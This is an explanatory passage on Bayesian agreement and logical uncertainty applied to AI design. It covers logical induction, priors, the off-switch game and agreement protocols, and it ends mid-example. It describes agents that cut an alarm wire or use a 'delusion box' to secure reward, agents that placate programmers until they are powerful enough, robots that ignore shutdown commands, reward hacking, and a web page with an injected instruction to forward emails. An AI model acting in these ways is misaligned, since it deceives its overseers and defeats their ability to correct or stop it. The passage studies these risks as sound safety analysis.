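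Suppose Ana and Ben wonder whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Ana runs a program that finds the digit, and Ben doesn't. Ben's credence of 0.1 seems reasonable, while Ana's is now 0 or 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this kind of uncertainty with the kind we have about a coin toss. Ben could work out the digit just by thinking, but not how an unseen coin landed.

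Standard probability theory does not allow Ben's 0.1. Coherence requires an agent to be at least as confident of a proposition as of anything that entails it. If the digit is a 7, that fact is a mathematical truth, so every proposition entails it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Ben would then have to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as he is that 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent also could not learn anything about the digit from Ana's program, because the agent would have been certain of the digit before the program ran.

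Even a machine that carried out a billion billion steps a second would need far longer than the age of the universe to find the 10^100th digit by any known method. Other problems cannot be solved by a program at any speed. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. An ideal agent would be certain of the answer in each case, so no agent that runs as a program can be ideal in this respect.

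*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) shows that even the weaker requirement that real agents' credences respect obvious entailments is much stronger than it looks. Suppose A obviously entails B, B obviously entails C, and so on through a long proof that ends in Z. An agent who respects every step is at least as confident of B as of A, at least as confident of C as of B, and therefore at least as confident of Z as of A, even though the entailment from A to Z may be far from obvious.

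Elga and Rayo propose that a person has several coherent sets of credences, and that different sets guide the person in different circumstances. In their example, two people try to complete an English word that has four blanks followed by "MT". Both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one thinks of it. Elga and Rayo suggest that both have the information they need, but only one can access it for the purpose of filling in blanks. If so, two people can share their evidence in the ordinary sense and still give different answers, even though neither has drawn a false conclusion.

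### Imitating an ideal conversation

Two ideal agents with a common prior need few messages to reach approximate agreement, but each message may take an enormous amount of calculation. If describing a state of the world takes 10,000 bits, there are 2^10,000 states to consider. Aaronson therefore asks whether agents who can't consider them all could still reach agreement honestly.

Agreement alone is too weak a test, because two agents could agree at once by ignoring their evidence and both announcing 1/3. Aaronson therefore requires the agents to imitate ideal Bayesians so closely that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows everything they know and reads the whole conversation, can hardly do better than chance at telling them from ideal Bayesians. He compares this with Turing's view that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking.

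He gives the agents two abilities. They can work out the truth or probability of the disputed proposition in any one state. They can also draw states at random, in proportion to the prior, from those that their own evidence leaves open or from those that the other agent's evidence would leave open. Ana then proceeds as follows:

1. She draws a large number of states that fit her evidence and takes the average probability of the proposition in them as her credence.
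2. For each state in her sample, she draws states that Ben would consider possible if it were actual, and uses them to estimate what his credence would be.
3. When Ben announces his credence, she gives more weight to the states in which he would have been likely to announce it, and recalculates her own.
4. Ben's later announcements also depend on what he has inferred from hers. To allow for this, she needs samples of what he would think she considers possible, and so on, with one layer of samples for each message in the conversation.

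Random sampling gives only approximate credences, which causes trouble if a message depends on whether a credence is above or below some threshold. When the exact credence is extremely close to the threshold, Ana can't draw enough samples to tell which side it is on. Aaronson solves this by having everyone, including ideal agents, add a small random amount to each credence before announcing it, so that a slight error hardly changes the chance of any particular message. With the noise, agents still come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after at most 2/(δε²) messages.

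The amount of computation the imitation requires doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for credences within 1/2 of each other with probability 1/2, a very weak form of agreement, the procedure uses the two abilities more than 2^36,864 times. Going through every state of a world that takes 10,000 bits to describe would be quicker.

Aaronson replies that the first efficient algorithm for a problem is often impractical and that later ones usually improve on it. He expects someone could reduce the exponent considerably. He also points out that his agents start each conversation with no way to sample only the states that fit the messages they receive, so they draw a huge number and discard nearly all of them. People can probably do better because they have had conversations before.

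Aaronson concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. His result only partly supports this. It shows that disagreement doesn't become harder to resolve just because people know more, but it doesn't show that any physical agent could carry out the imitation. It also assumes that the agents can sample from their prior and evaluate the proposition in any state. For the digit of pi, evaluating the proposition amounts to finding the digit, since the answer is the same in every state. The theorem therefore covers agents who are uncertain about the world, but it doesn't apply to two agents who differ only because one has finished a calculation.

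Robin Hanson had earlier studied agents of limited ability, whom he called "Bayesian wannabes". According to Aaronson, Hanson showed that, under certain assumptions, two such agents who agree to disagree about the world must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, such as a mathematical fact. So a dispute that seems to be about evidence may be partly about what follows from it.

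After setting complexity aside, Aaronson attributes lasting disagreement to differences in people's priors. He thinks a Sunday-school teacher, for example, helps give children their priors. He also suggests that a prior can be part of who someone is. Shakespeare's Caesar, for instance, thinks he is unlikely to come to harm on the Ides of March because a man who thought otherwise wouldn't be Caesar. Aaronson denies that this makes every prior rational. But his argument moves quickly from complexity to priors, and he lists other possible causes of disagreement, including self-deceit and mistrust, that his theorem doesn't rule out.

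### Prices for unproved sentences

Ben still needs some way to arrive at 0.1 for the digit, and to do better than guess about other mathematical questions he can't yet settle. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for this that they call *logical induction*. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market:

1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence of some formal language. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a credence of 0.1.
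2. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
3. Traders look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. Each trader must be an efficient program, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
4. On any day, the published theorems leave open various ways for the remaining sentences to be true or false, and each of these gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit over time.
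5. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Suppose a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the sentence is proved, and gains 50 cents every day after that. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither of two sentences is provable, but it is a theorem that at least one of them is true, and the reasoner prices them at 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares in each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10.

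The traders' orders also have to change smoothly as prices change, because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". Traders should buy this sentence if its price is below 50 cents, since it is then true, and sell it otherwise. If they switched abruptly from buying to selling, the reasoner would have no safe price to set, but if they switch smoothly, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

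Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any process of deduction, some program meets this standard. They present the standard as a weaker version of the usual argument from sure losses. No system of bets can guarantee that a coherent reasoner loses, while a logical inductor need only be safe from the systems that an efficient program can find. It may therefore violate even simple entailments for a while, so it avoids Elga and Rayo's chain.

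A logical inductor can give true claims high credence long before anyone has proved them. For example, a very slow program might output only 0, 1 or 2 whatever number it receives, even though no proof covers all the numbers at once. Running the program on the number *n* would prove that its output is 0, 1 or 2, but this might take far more than *n* days. A logical inductor still gives the claim about *n* a high credence by day *n*, for all large enough *n*. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying the claims at low prices and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor's confidence with how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

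### What two logical inductors must agree on

Suppose that Ana and Ben are both logical inductors and receive the same published theorems. They must eventually agree about everything that can be proved or refuted, because their credences approach 1 in each theorem and 0 in each refutable sentence. They must also agree about some patterns well before the proofs arrive. When *n* is large, both will be nearly certain by day *n* that the slow program will output 0, 1 or 2 on *n*, though they may not know which. If no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, then for large *n* both will give about 0.1 to "the *n*th digit is a 7" on day *n*, because a trader could profit from any other figure in the long run.

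None of this ensures that they agree by any particular date. The standard forbids only unlimited gains, and a trader can make only a finite amount of money in a million days. Ana's prices could therefore be absurd for the first million days, and she would still count as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees either hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long they take. As with the merging of opinions, the agents are certain to agree eventually, but this may happen too late for any decision they have to make.

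Ana and Ben may never agree on some questions. For example, the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. Suppose Ana's price for it settles at 30 cents and Ben's at 60. A trader who thinks Ana's price is too low can buy a share every day, but deduction never rules out that the hypothesis is false, so the trader's possible loss grows without limit. This trader therefore doesn't exploit Ana, and a trader who sells to Ben every day doesn't exploit him either.

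Logical induction limits how far apart Ana and Ben can be. Ana's price can't sink to 0, because a trader could then buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but its shares would be worth an unlimited amount if the hypothesis were true. Nor can the price rise to 1, because a trader could bet against the hypothesis in the same way. Each reasoner's final credences must also be coherent. But many coherent sets of credences meet these conditions, and more computing time won't narrow them to one. Ana and Ben are thus left with something much like a difference in priors, this time about mathematics.

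### Agents that predict each other

Ana may also need to predict what Ben will do when his behaviour depends on what he expects her to do. Aaronson points out that if Ana's and Ben's brains each store *n* bits, Ana would seem to need a brain with more than *n* bits to consider every state the two brains could be in. He does not solve this puzzle, but he notes that only a tiny part of anyone's brain is likely to matter to a given conversation.

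Game theorists call a similar difficulty the *grain of truth problem*. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in an endlessly repeated game who each play optimally by their own credences and start with some positive probability, the grain of truth, on the others' actual policies. They proved in 1993 that such players will come close to an equilibrium, in which none of them can gain much by changing policy alone. The grain of truth plays the same role as the merging theorem's condition that agents not rule out what others think possible.

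The best policy for an agent with a given list of hypotheses is usually not on the list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any one round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then to defect in every later round. The best response is a policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth, meaning that each has considered the policy the other follows. But if they also allow for tit for tat, the policy of copying the other player's last move, their best responses are no longer among the policies they considered.

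A universal prior doesn't solve this, because it covers only computable policies and an agent that uses it can't be computable. Leike and colleagues instead give all the agents access to a *reflective oracle*. An agent can ask the oracle whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

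The oracle's random answers prevent paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would always output 0 and the answer would be wrong. Always returning no would fail in the same way. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed.

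Leike and colleagues prove that the policies available to programs with such an oracle include every computable policy and the best policies for Bayesian agents whose priors cover this whole class. Two equally powerful agents can therefore each include the other among their hypotheses. An ordinary program can approximate a suitable oracle as closely as anyone likes, but it can't determine when its approximation is good enough. The agents must also start with the same oracle, which their intelligence doesn't ensure, because the rules leave some answers open and so allow different oracles.

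Even with a grain of truth, agents who don't know what game they are playing may never reach an equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three and would win every round by always showing heads. The second could win every round by learning the first player's pattern. But neither will change strategy if both have dogmatic priors, under which any departure from their habits would probably end all future rewards. Leike and colleagues show that agents who explore by Thompson sampling approach an equilibrium.

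### What a speaker chooses to report

Predicting other agents also matters when one of them is a source of evidence. Suppose Ben tosses the possibly biased coin six times and truthfully tells Ana about three tosses that landed heads. Ana starts at 0.5. If Ben had decided beforehand to report the first three tosses, whatever they were, her credence that the coin is biased should rise to 0.80. But suppose he reports three heads whenever he has at least three. The chance of that is 0.98 if the coin is biased and 0.66 if it is fair, so her credence should rise only to

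> (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.66) ≈ 0.60.

If Ana doesn't know Ben's policy for choosing what to report, she should consider each policy he might have and work out how likely it was to produce what he said. This is easy when there are only two possible policies. The AI researcher Abram Demski has argued that in general no listener can do it perfectly, because understanding why a speaker said one thing could require knowing everything the speaker will ever say.

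Suppose Ben is a program that reports true mathematical statements one after another without end. An ideal listener who knew the program would be certain whether it would ever report a given statement, but Turing's result implies that no listener that is itself a program can work this out for every possible speaker. Two such listeners might therefore start with the same prior over speakers, hear the same honest reports, and still end with different credences because one has traced the consequences of Ben's program further than the other.

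## What an AI system starts from and what it takes as given

Anyone who builds a reasoning machine has to give it a starting point and a way to take in evidence, even though philosophers haven't agreed on either. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists epistemology among the things a designer must choose, along with the system's goals, its decision theory and whether people will review its plans. For a Bayesian system, he treats the epistemology as its prior.

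### The prior as a design choice

A system with a hopeless prior would learn very little, so it probably couldn't do much harm. Bostrom worries more about a prior that works well almost everywhere but is wrong about one important matter. His example is a prior that gives probability 0 to the universe being infinite. Suppose one system has this prior and another gives an infinite universe a probability of one in a million. Astronomers make ten independent observations, each ten times as likely if the universe is infinite as if it is finite. The second system's odds rise to about 10,000 to 1 in favour, while the first system's credence is still 0. The two systems might design equally good bridges and medicines, so tests of those skills wouldn't reveal the difference.

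Bostrom is more hopeful about moderate errors, because plenty of evidence tends to correct them. The theorems on merging support him only in part, because they don't cover possibilities that a system has ruled out or questions that no observation bears on. Bostrom himself mentions a prior that excludes irreducible moral facts. He suggests that designers aim for basic principles that match those governing their own thinking, since the designers would judge a system with different principles to be reasoning incorrectly.

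A system that has to learn what people value also needs a criterion for which of its percepts count as evidence for which hypotheses about those values. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to realise whatever values a letter in a sealed envelope describes. The agent hasn't read the letter, but it can guess that "minimise unnecessary suffering" is more likely than "cover all lakes with plastic bags", and it has reason to find out more, which requires such a criterion.

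An agent can't easily learn from experience what to count as evidence, because what it learns from experience depends on what it already counts as evidence. Suppose two systems watch a woman who smokes every day and often says that she wishes she didn't. A system that counts only what people do as evidence of what they value will conclude that she values smoking, while one that counts only what they say on reflection will conclude that she values quitting. Watching her for another year would make each system more confident in its own conclusion.

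Bostrom also describes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for how such a system should interpret its programmers' statements. The system would start with a high credence in claims such as "misleading the programmers is unfriendly", but would not treat them as beyond question. It would take the programmers' words as evidence of what they meant, so it could allow for a typing error.

### Whether to leave the choice to the system

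The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks designers may not have to choose a prior. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he begins with a common description of the AI system he wants, one that takes the action with the highest expected value. The value of a possible world is how good he would judge it to be after an ideal process of reflection. But calculating expected value requires a probability for each world and a theory of how actions affect outcomes.

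He therefore proposes to apply the same definition to actions instead of worlds:

> U′(a) = how good he would judge action *a* to be after an ideal process of reflection.

The system takes the action that it estimates has the highest U′. The reflection would then also settle questions about the right prior, and meanwhile the system behaves sensibly by allowing for its uncertainty about the answer. Christiano thinks U′ is no harder to define than the value of a world, and may be easier, since worlds are vast and complicated.

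Christiano argues that the people reflecting need only be as wise as the AI, even if they can't foresee every consequence of an action, because a benefit that the AI can't anticipate can't guide its choice. He is less sure whether anyone could organise an advanced system around U′, since such a system may not work by comparing the expected values of its actions one at a time. He calls this the best reason to study decision theory now.

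The proposal reduces what a designer must settle, but the agent still needs a prior. An agent that is uncertain what people would conclude after reflection has credences about it, and those depend partly on its starting prior. If that prior made the agent nearly certain that people would approve of some irreversible action, it might take the action before finding out that they wouldn't. Bostrom raises a similar worry about letting a system work out its own decision theory.

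Soares and Fallenstein (2014) take a more cautious view in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. They think it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. For example, people who understand ideal Bayesian inference might ask a very capable system for better approximations to it. People without probability theory could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence in claims, and would find it much harder to make sure they had asked the right question. Soares and Fallenstein add that no problem can be safely handed to a highly intelligent system that has incentives to deceive its programmers.

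They also considered some questions about priors unsolved. Solomonoff's theory treats the agent as separate from its environment, but a real machine is part of the world it is trying to understand. It should consider only worlds that contain it, and nobody had said precisely which worlds those are or what it would mean to prefer simpler ones. There was also no satisfactory prior for uncertainty about mathematics. Logical induction, published two years later, made progress on that problem but did not single out one prior.

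Soares and Fallenstein disagree with Christiano less than it first appears. They accept that early AI systems could do much of the remaining work if people had good enough reason to trust them, and Christiano says only that he isn't yet convinced that decision theory can't be delegated. The two sides differ over how much people need to understand before delegating the work.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Herrmann, Chari and colleagues ask when it is rational to delegate decisions to an AI whose values are imperfectly aligned with one's own. They find that trusting it with every decision requires near-perfect alignment, even if it is a transparent Bayesian agent. Since a prior can affect any decision, letting an AI choose its own prior comes close to trusting it with every decision. Christiano could reply that his system would aim at people's own considered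 judgements, but his opponents doubt that anyone knows how to build a system that reliably does that.

### An alarm and what it shows

A system with an excellent prior can still go wrong by conditionalising on the wrong proposition. Suppose a program runs a chemical plant in which there is a dangerous leak on 1 per cent of days. An alarm sounds on 99 per cent of the days with a leak and on 2 per cent of the others. One day it sounds. If the program conditionalises on "the alarm sounded", its credence in a leak becomes

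> (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.0099 / 0.0297 = 1/3.

If the program conditionalises on "there is a leak", its credence in a leak becomes 1. This can easily happen without anyone having decided that it should, because a programmer only has to write a line that records a leak as a fact whenever the alarm sounds. Few theories of evidence would allow this. On Williamson's theory, for example, the program would have to know that there is a leak, and an alarm that is wrong two times out of three can't give it that knowledge.

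The difference grows when more evidence arrives. Suppose an inspector visits and reports no leak. The program treats the inspector as equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful inspector misses 5 per cent of leaks and a careless one misses half, but neither ever reports a leak that isn't there.

| What the program conditionalised on | Credence in a leak after the alarm | Credence in a leak after the inspection | Credence that the inspector is careless |
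|---|---|---|---|
| "The alarm sounded" | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| "There is a leak" | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |

In the second case, the program can explain the inspector's report only as an oversight, so it becomes confident that the inspector is bad at the job and gives less weight to the next report too. The program has followed Bayes' theorem throughout, but its false certainty about one thing has made it less able to learn from a source that could have helped it.

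Whether this changes what the program does depends on the costs. Suppose closing the plant costs $1 million and running it with a leak costs $2 million. If the program's credence in a leak is 1/3, it should keep the plant open while someone checks, but if it is certain of a leak, it should close the plant. If running with a leak would cost $50 million, it should close the plant either way. But a program that is certain of a leak could never learn from inspections that it was safe to reopen.

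Reports can also mislead a system that is wrong about how they are related, even when every report is genuine. Suppose three monitoring programs read the same alarm and each sends the control program a warning. The control program has learned only that one alarm sounded, so its credence should still be 1/3. If its only mistake is to treat the warnings as three independent alarms, it multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, three times, and its credence rises to 0.9992.

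This mistake may become easier to make as AI systems write more of what other AI systems read. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of recently published American news articles. A system that finds the same claim on five websites may have found one claim that four other systems copied. The paper recommends technical systems that record where information comes from. The control program would need such a record to tell whether three alarms should count as three or as one.

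### Inputs an agent can change

The control program in the last example could receive warnings but couldn't interfere with them. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider agents that can. They give an agent much like AIXI a *delusion box*, which lets it change its inputs to whatever it likes.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares four agents that seek reward, a goal, correct prediction of their inputs, and knowledge, respectively. Each can use a "delusion box" to change its own inputs, and only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves completely as expected. According to the forum entry *delusion box*, a reward-seeking agent's utility depends only on its inputs, so it would replace them with whatever input indicates the highest reward, regardless of what happened outside. Similarly, an agent that wants only to predict its inputs could give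 itself an endless row of zeros. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do this, because it would learn nothing from inputs it had written itself.

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent's code is part of its environment, so the environment could alter or destroy it. They show that under reasonable conditions, a reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This makes sense if the agent can give itself the maximum reward for as long as it exists.

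An agent can tamper with the signal that determines its reward without deceiving itself. Suppose the program at the plant earns a reward for every hour in which the alarm is silent, and finds that it can cut the alarm's wire. When the alarm works, a silent day lowers the program's credence in a leak from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. After it cuts the wire, the alarm will be silent whether or not there is a leak, so its credence should stay at 1 in 100. A program that conditionalises on all it has learned will keep its credence there and still cut the wire, because its reward depends on silence and not on safety. A program that takes "the alarm is silent" to mean "there is no leak" would also come to believe, mistakenly, that the plant was safe.

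Soares and Fallenstein expect very capable reward-seeking agents to look for ways to seize control of their inputs. Punishing these attempts might not help, since the agent would then have an incentive to placate its programmers until it was powerful enough to succeed. They conclude that we should judge an agent by what happens in the world rather than by what it observes.

An agent's goals can be defined over its model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach as the natural way to prevent *wireheading*, in which an agent manipulates its own reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a program whose goal is to prevent leaks, as represented in its model, would gain nothing from cutting the wire to its leak detector, because that wouldn't make a leak any less likely. The approach requires an accurate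 model, but an agent without one has more basic problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

An accurate model may not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent whose goal is to produce diamond, which its designers have defined by how its atoms are arranged. If the agent models the world in terms of quantum physics, it could predict every observation correctly and still have to work out which parts of its model count as atoms. If the program at the plant records "no leak" as a fact whenever the alarm is silent, its model will show a safe plant after it cuts the wire, so goals defined over the model won't protect anyone.

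### Instructions as evidence

An instruction from a person is another input, and an agent can treat it as evidence about what people want. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model, the *off-switch game*, to work out when an agent that does this will let a person switch it off. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but is unsure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the human either approve the action or switch it off. If the human knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth the average of U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. The robot should therefore wait, because

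> E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot has credence 0.7 that the action is worth 10 and 0.3 that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, while waiting for a human who never errs has an expected value of 7. If the human chooses correctly only with probability *r*, whichever the action is worth, waiting has an expected value of

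> 0.7 × 10 × *r* − 0.3 × 10 × (1 − *r*) = 10*r* − 3.

This is more than 4 only if *r* is greater than 0.7. So in this example, the robot should defer only to someone who is more likely than it is to be right about the action. A robot with credence 0.99 that the action is good should wait only for a human who is right more than 99 per cent of the time. That is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but otherwise it is dangerous.

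Ryan Carey showed in 2018, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that errors in an agent's model of what people want can remove its incentive to obey. In the example above, suppose a programmer accidentally leaves out the hypothesis that the action is harmful. The robot is then certain that the action is worth 10. If it thinks the human chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 9, so it acts at once. If the human shouts at it to stop, the robot will ignore the instruction, which was meant to protect people from errors, because it will take it for one of the human's occasional mistakes, just as the program at the plant blamed the inspector.

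Carey's result leaves room for agents to treat instructions as evidence, but it shows that this can't be the only safeguard. The safeguard works only if the agent's prior is roughly right, and a designer is most likely to need the off switch when the prior is wrong. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small part of the system works correctly. Soares and Fallenstein make the related point that an agent that is uncertain about values may accept corrections within its framework for learning values but resist changes to the framework itself.

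An agent may also have a reason to influence whether the instruction arrives. Soares and Fallenstein describe the unsolved *shutdown problem* of giving an agent preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press. This resembles the alarm wire problem because the button is an input that the agent might control.

### What language models take from their context

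Training a language model adjusts a very large set of numbers so that the model predicts text well, and later training shapes how it answers people. The result functions partly as a prior, because when two patterns fit the training data equally well, features of the network and the training method help determine which one the model follows in new cases. But the model doesn't contain an explicit list of hypotheses with a probability for each, so nobody can look up its prior probability for a claim and correct it. It also doesn't contain a record of the propositions it has conditionalised on.

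A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text given the text so far. In that limited sense, it conditions on the words having appeared, not on their being true. If a web page in its context gives the library's closing time as six, that time may still be wrong. Whether the model treats the stated time as a report or as a fact depends on what it learned in training.

The 2025 versions of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, give quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default. A model should treat any instructions in them as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar rule for documents, search results and tool outputs. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account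 that the email contains them when it decides what to do, but shouldn't simply obey them.

The reasoning behind such rules can be stated in Bayesian terms. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page includes an instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The instruction is good evidence that whoever wrote it wants the emails. But that person would have written it whether or not the user wanted to share them, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The model's credence that the user wants to share the emails should stay as it was, very low.

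An AI system can believe a source without taking orders from it. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless clear evidence shows it is faulty, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. This leaves the model to judge how reliable each source is. The constitution also says that Claude should be wary of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, but less so if they only ask it to be safer. That makes sense even if both kinds of message are equally likely to be fake, because a fake message that makes Claude too careful usually does less harm than one that makes it not careful enough.

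Sources that do have authority over what an AI agent should do can also be mistaken about the facts. Suppose a developer tells an agent that the computer network it will work on is a simulation, and suppose 99 per cent of such statements are true. The agent then finds what look like real customers' records, which are 50 times as likely to appear on a real network as on a simulated one. If it conditionalises on "the developer said that this is a simulation", its odds that the network is simulated fall from 99:1 to about 2:1. That leaves about a one in three chance that the network is real, which is reason enough to stop and ask. If it conditionalises on "this is a simulation", its credence stays at 1, and it will treat the records as a realistic detail of the simulation.

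Rules like those of OpenAI and Anthropic describe how models should treat their inputs, but a model may not follow them. It is also hard to tell from a model's answer whether it took a statement as fact or as a report that was probably true, because the answer would usually be the same. Marchal and colleagues suggest judging AI systems by what they do. On their view, a system needn't understand truth for its outputs to be justified, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. To test this reliability, testers would have to give models wrong inputs and see whether the models change their answers when better evidence arrives.

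## Protocols and measurements of agreement between AI systems and people

An AI system that properly accounts for its inputs can still disagree with its users or with an equally capable system. Some researchers have tried to prove how quickly AI systems and people could come to agree, and others have measured how similar existing language models are.

### Agreement as a model of alignment

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats aligning AI systems with people as a problem of reaching agreement. N agents, some human and some artificial, consider M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents don't know which state is actual, so each has an expected score for each objective, and they take turns announcing these. They succeed if, with probability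 greater than 1 − δ, every two agents' expected scores end up within ε of each other on every objective.

The agents may start with different priors. Nayebi measures the distance between two priors, ν, by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities for each state. If Ana's prior that a coin is biased is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.1, their priors differ by 0.4 on "biased" and 0.4 on "fair", so ν is 0.8.

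His most general result is a lower bound. However clever the agents are, and however they communicate, there are objectives and priors for which they must exchange on the order of

> M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The formula leaves out a constant, so it shows only how the cost grows. Doubling the number of objectives doubles it, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Precision is cheap by comparison, since going from a tolerance of one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the cost.

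Nayebi also gives an upper bound. If D is the largest number of states that any objective depends on, the agents need at most on the order of

> M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. The second term comes from Aaronson's bound for agents with a common prior, and the first is the cost of getting one. In Nayebi's proof, while the agents disagree, every round of about N messages lets at least one agent distinguish states that it couldn't distinguish before. An agent can make fewer than D such distinctions before it can tell all the states apart, so N agents need at most about N²D messages for each objective.

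This first stage looks doubtful in general. It assumes that if two agents disagree, some announcement will surprise one of them and so reveal something about the state. That is true if they have a common prior, but it can fail if they don't. Suppose Ana and Ben have no private evidence about the coin. Ana will announce 0.5 and Ben 0.1 whether or not it is biased, so their announcements reveal nothing about it, and they could keep disagreeing forever. To agree, they would need new evidence, or one of them would have to adopt a different prior. The lower bound doesn't depend on this stage.

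The number of states matters because it doubles with every yes-or-no detail an objective depends on, so thirty details give about a billion states. Nayebi proves that the amount of communication must grow with D × ν for a narrower class of methods, in which agents first build a common prior and no single bit changes anyone's view too sharply.

Real agents also have to do the calculations. Nayebi extends Aaronson's procedure, which uses random sampling to imitate ideal Bayesians. Even for two agents who share a prior, have one objective and accept very loose agreement, with ε and δ both at 1/2, his formula gives about 10^(10^13) steps, far more than the roughly 5 × 10^79 atoms in the universe. A better procedure than Nayebi's or Aaronson's might be far quicker. The problem of rare events is harder to avoid. If two agents differ only about an accident with a probability of one in a million,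 and they can learn only by drawing cases at random, they will need about a million draws to expect to see one.

Nayebi infers that encoding all human values in AI systems is intractable and that people should agree on a short list of values. He also concludes that *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its objective in ways that defeat the objective's purpose, is inevitable when there are many states. He therefore recommends testing the situations in which failure would be most dangerous, instead of trying to cover every situation.

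The advice is sensible, but the bounds support it less firmly than this suggests. They describe worst cases, and M counts only objectives that the agents must settle separately. If a few principles determine most of what people value, M could be small even though a full list of values would be long. Critics have pointed out that language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text before anyone tries to align them. The stage of training at which models learn this matters because text is plentiful and human overseers' attention is scarce, even though the information has to be supplied at some stage. The sampling result shows that testers for reward hacking will miss some rare states, but whether a system will exploit those states depends on what its training rewarded and how hard it searches.

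Agreement in credence may also be the wrong model of alignment. A swindler and a clear-sighted victim may agree exactly about how much the victim will lose. In Nayebi's framework, the agents have the same scoring functions and differ only in their beliefs about the state of the world. A system that knows what people want but has other aims could therefore pass the test.

A system could also reach agreement by changing people's minds. Marchal and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models already influence people's political beliefs and choice of words. If a system persuaded its overseers of its mistaken view of a drug's safety, this would count as success under the framework.

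Agreement is also not always necessary, since a robot that waits for human approval can behave well while believing that the human is wrong. Nayebi presents the framework as a best case, and argues that if agreement is hard for ideal agents who want to cooperate, it will be at least as hard for real ones. This is a fair argument about systems whose good behaviour depends on sharing people's expectations, but not all systems need to depend on that.

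### Replacing the common prior with a track record

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, do without a common prior by having two parties make predictions about many cases and learn each time what happened. They have in mind a doctor and a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can examine the patient. Suppose they want to know whether today's patient has an infection:

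1. The model reads the patient's records and announces a probability of 0.6.
2. The doctor, who has also examined the patient, hears this and announces 0.8.
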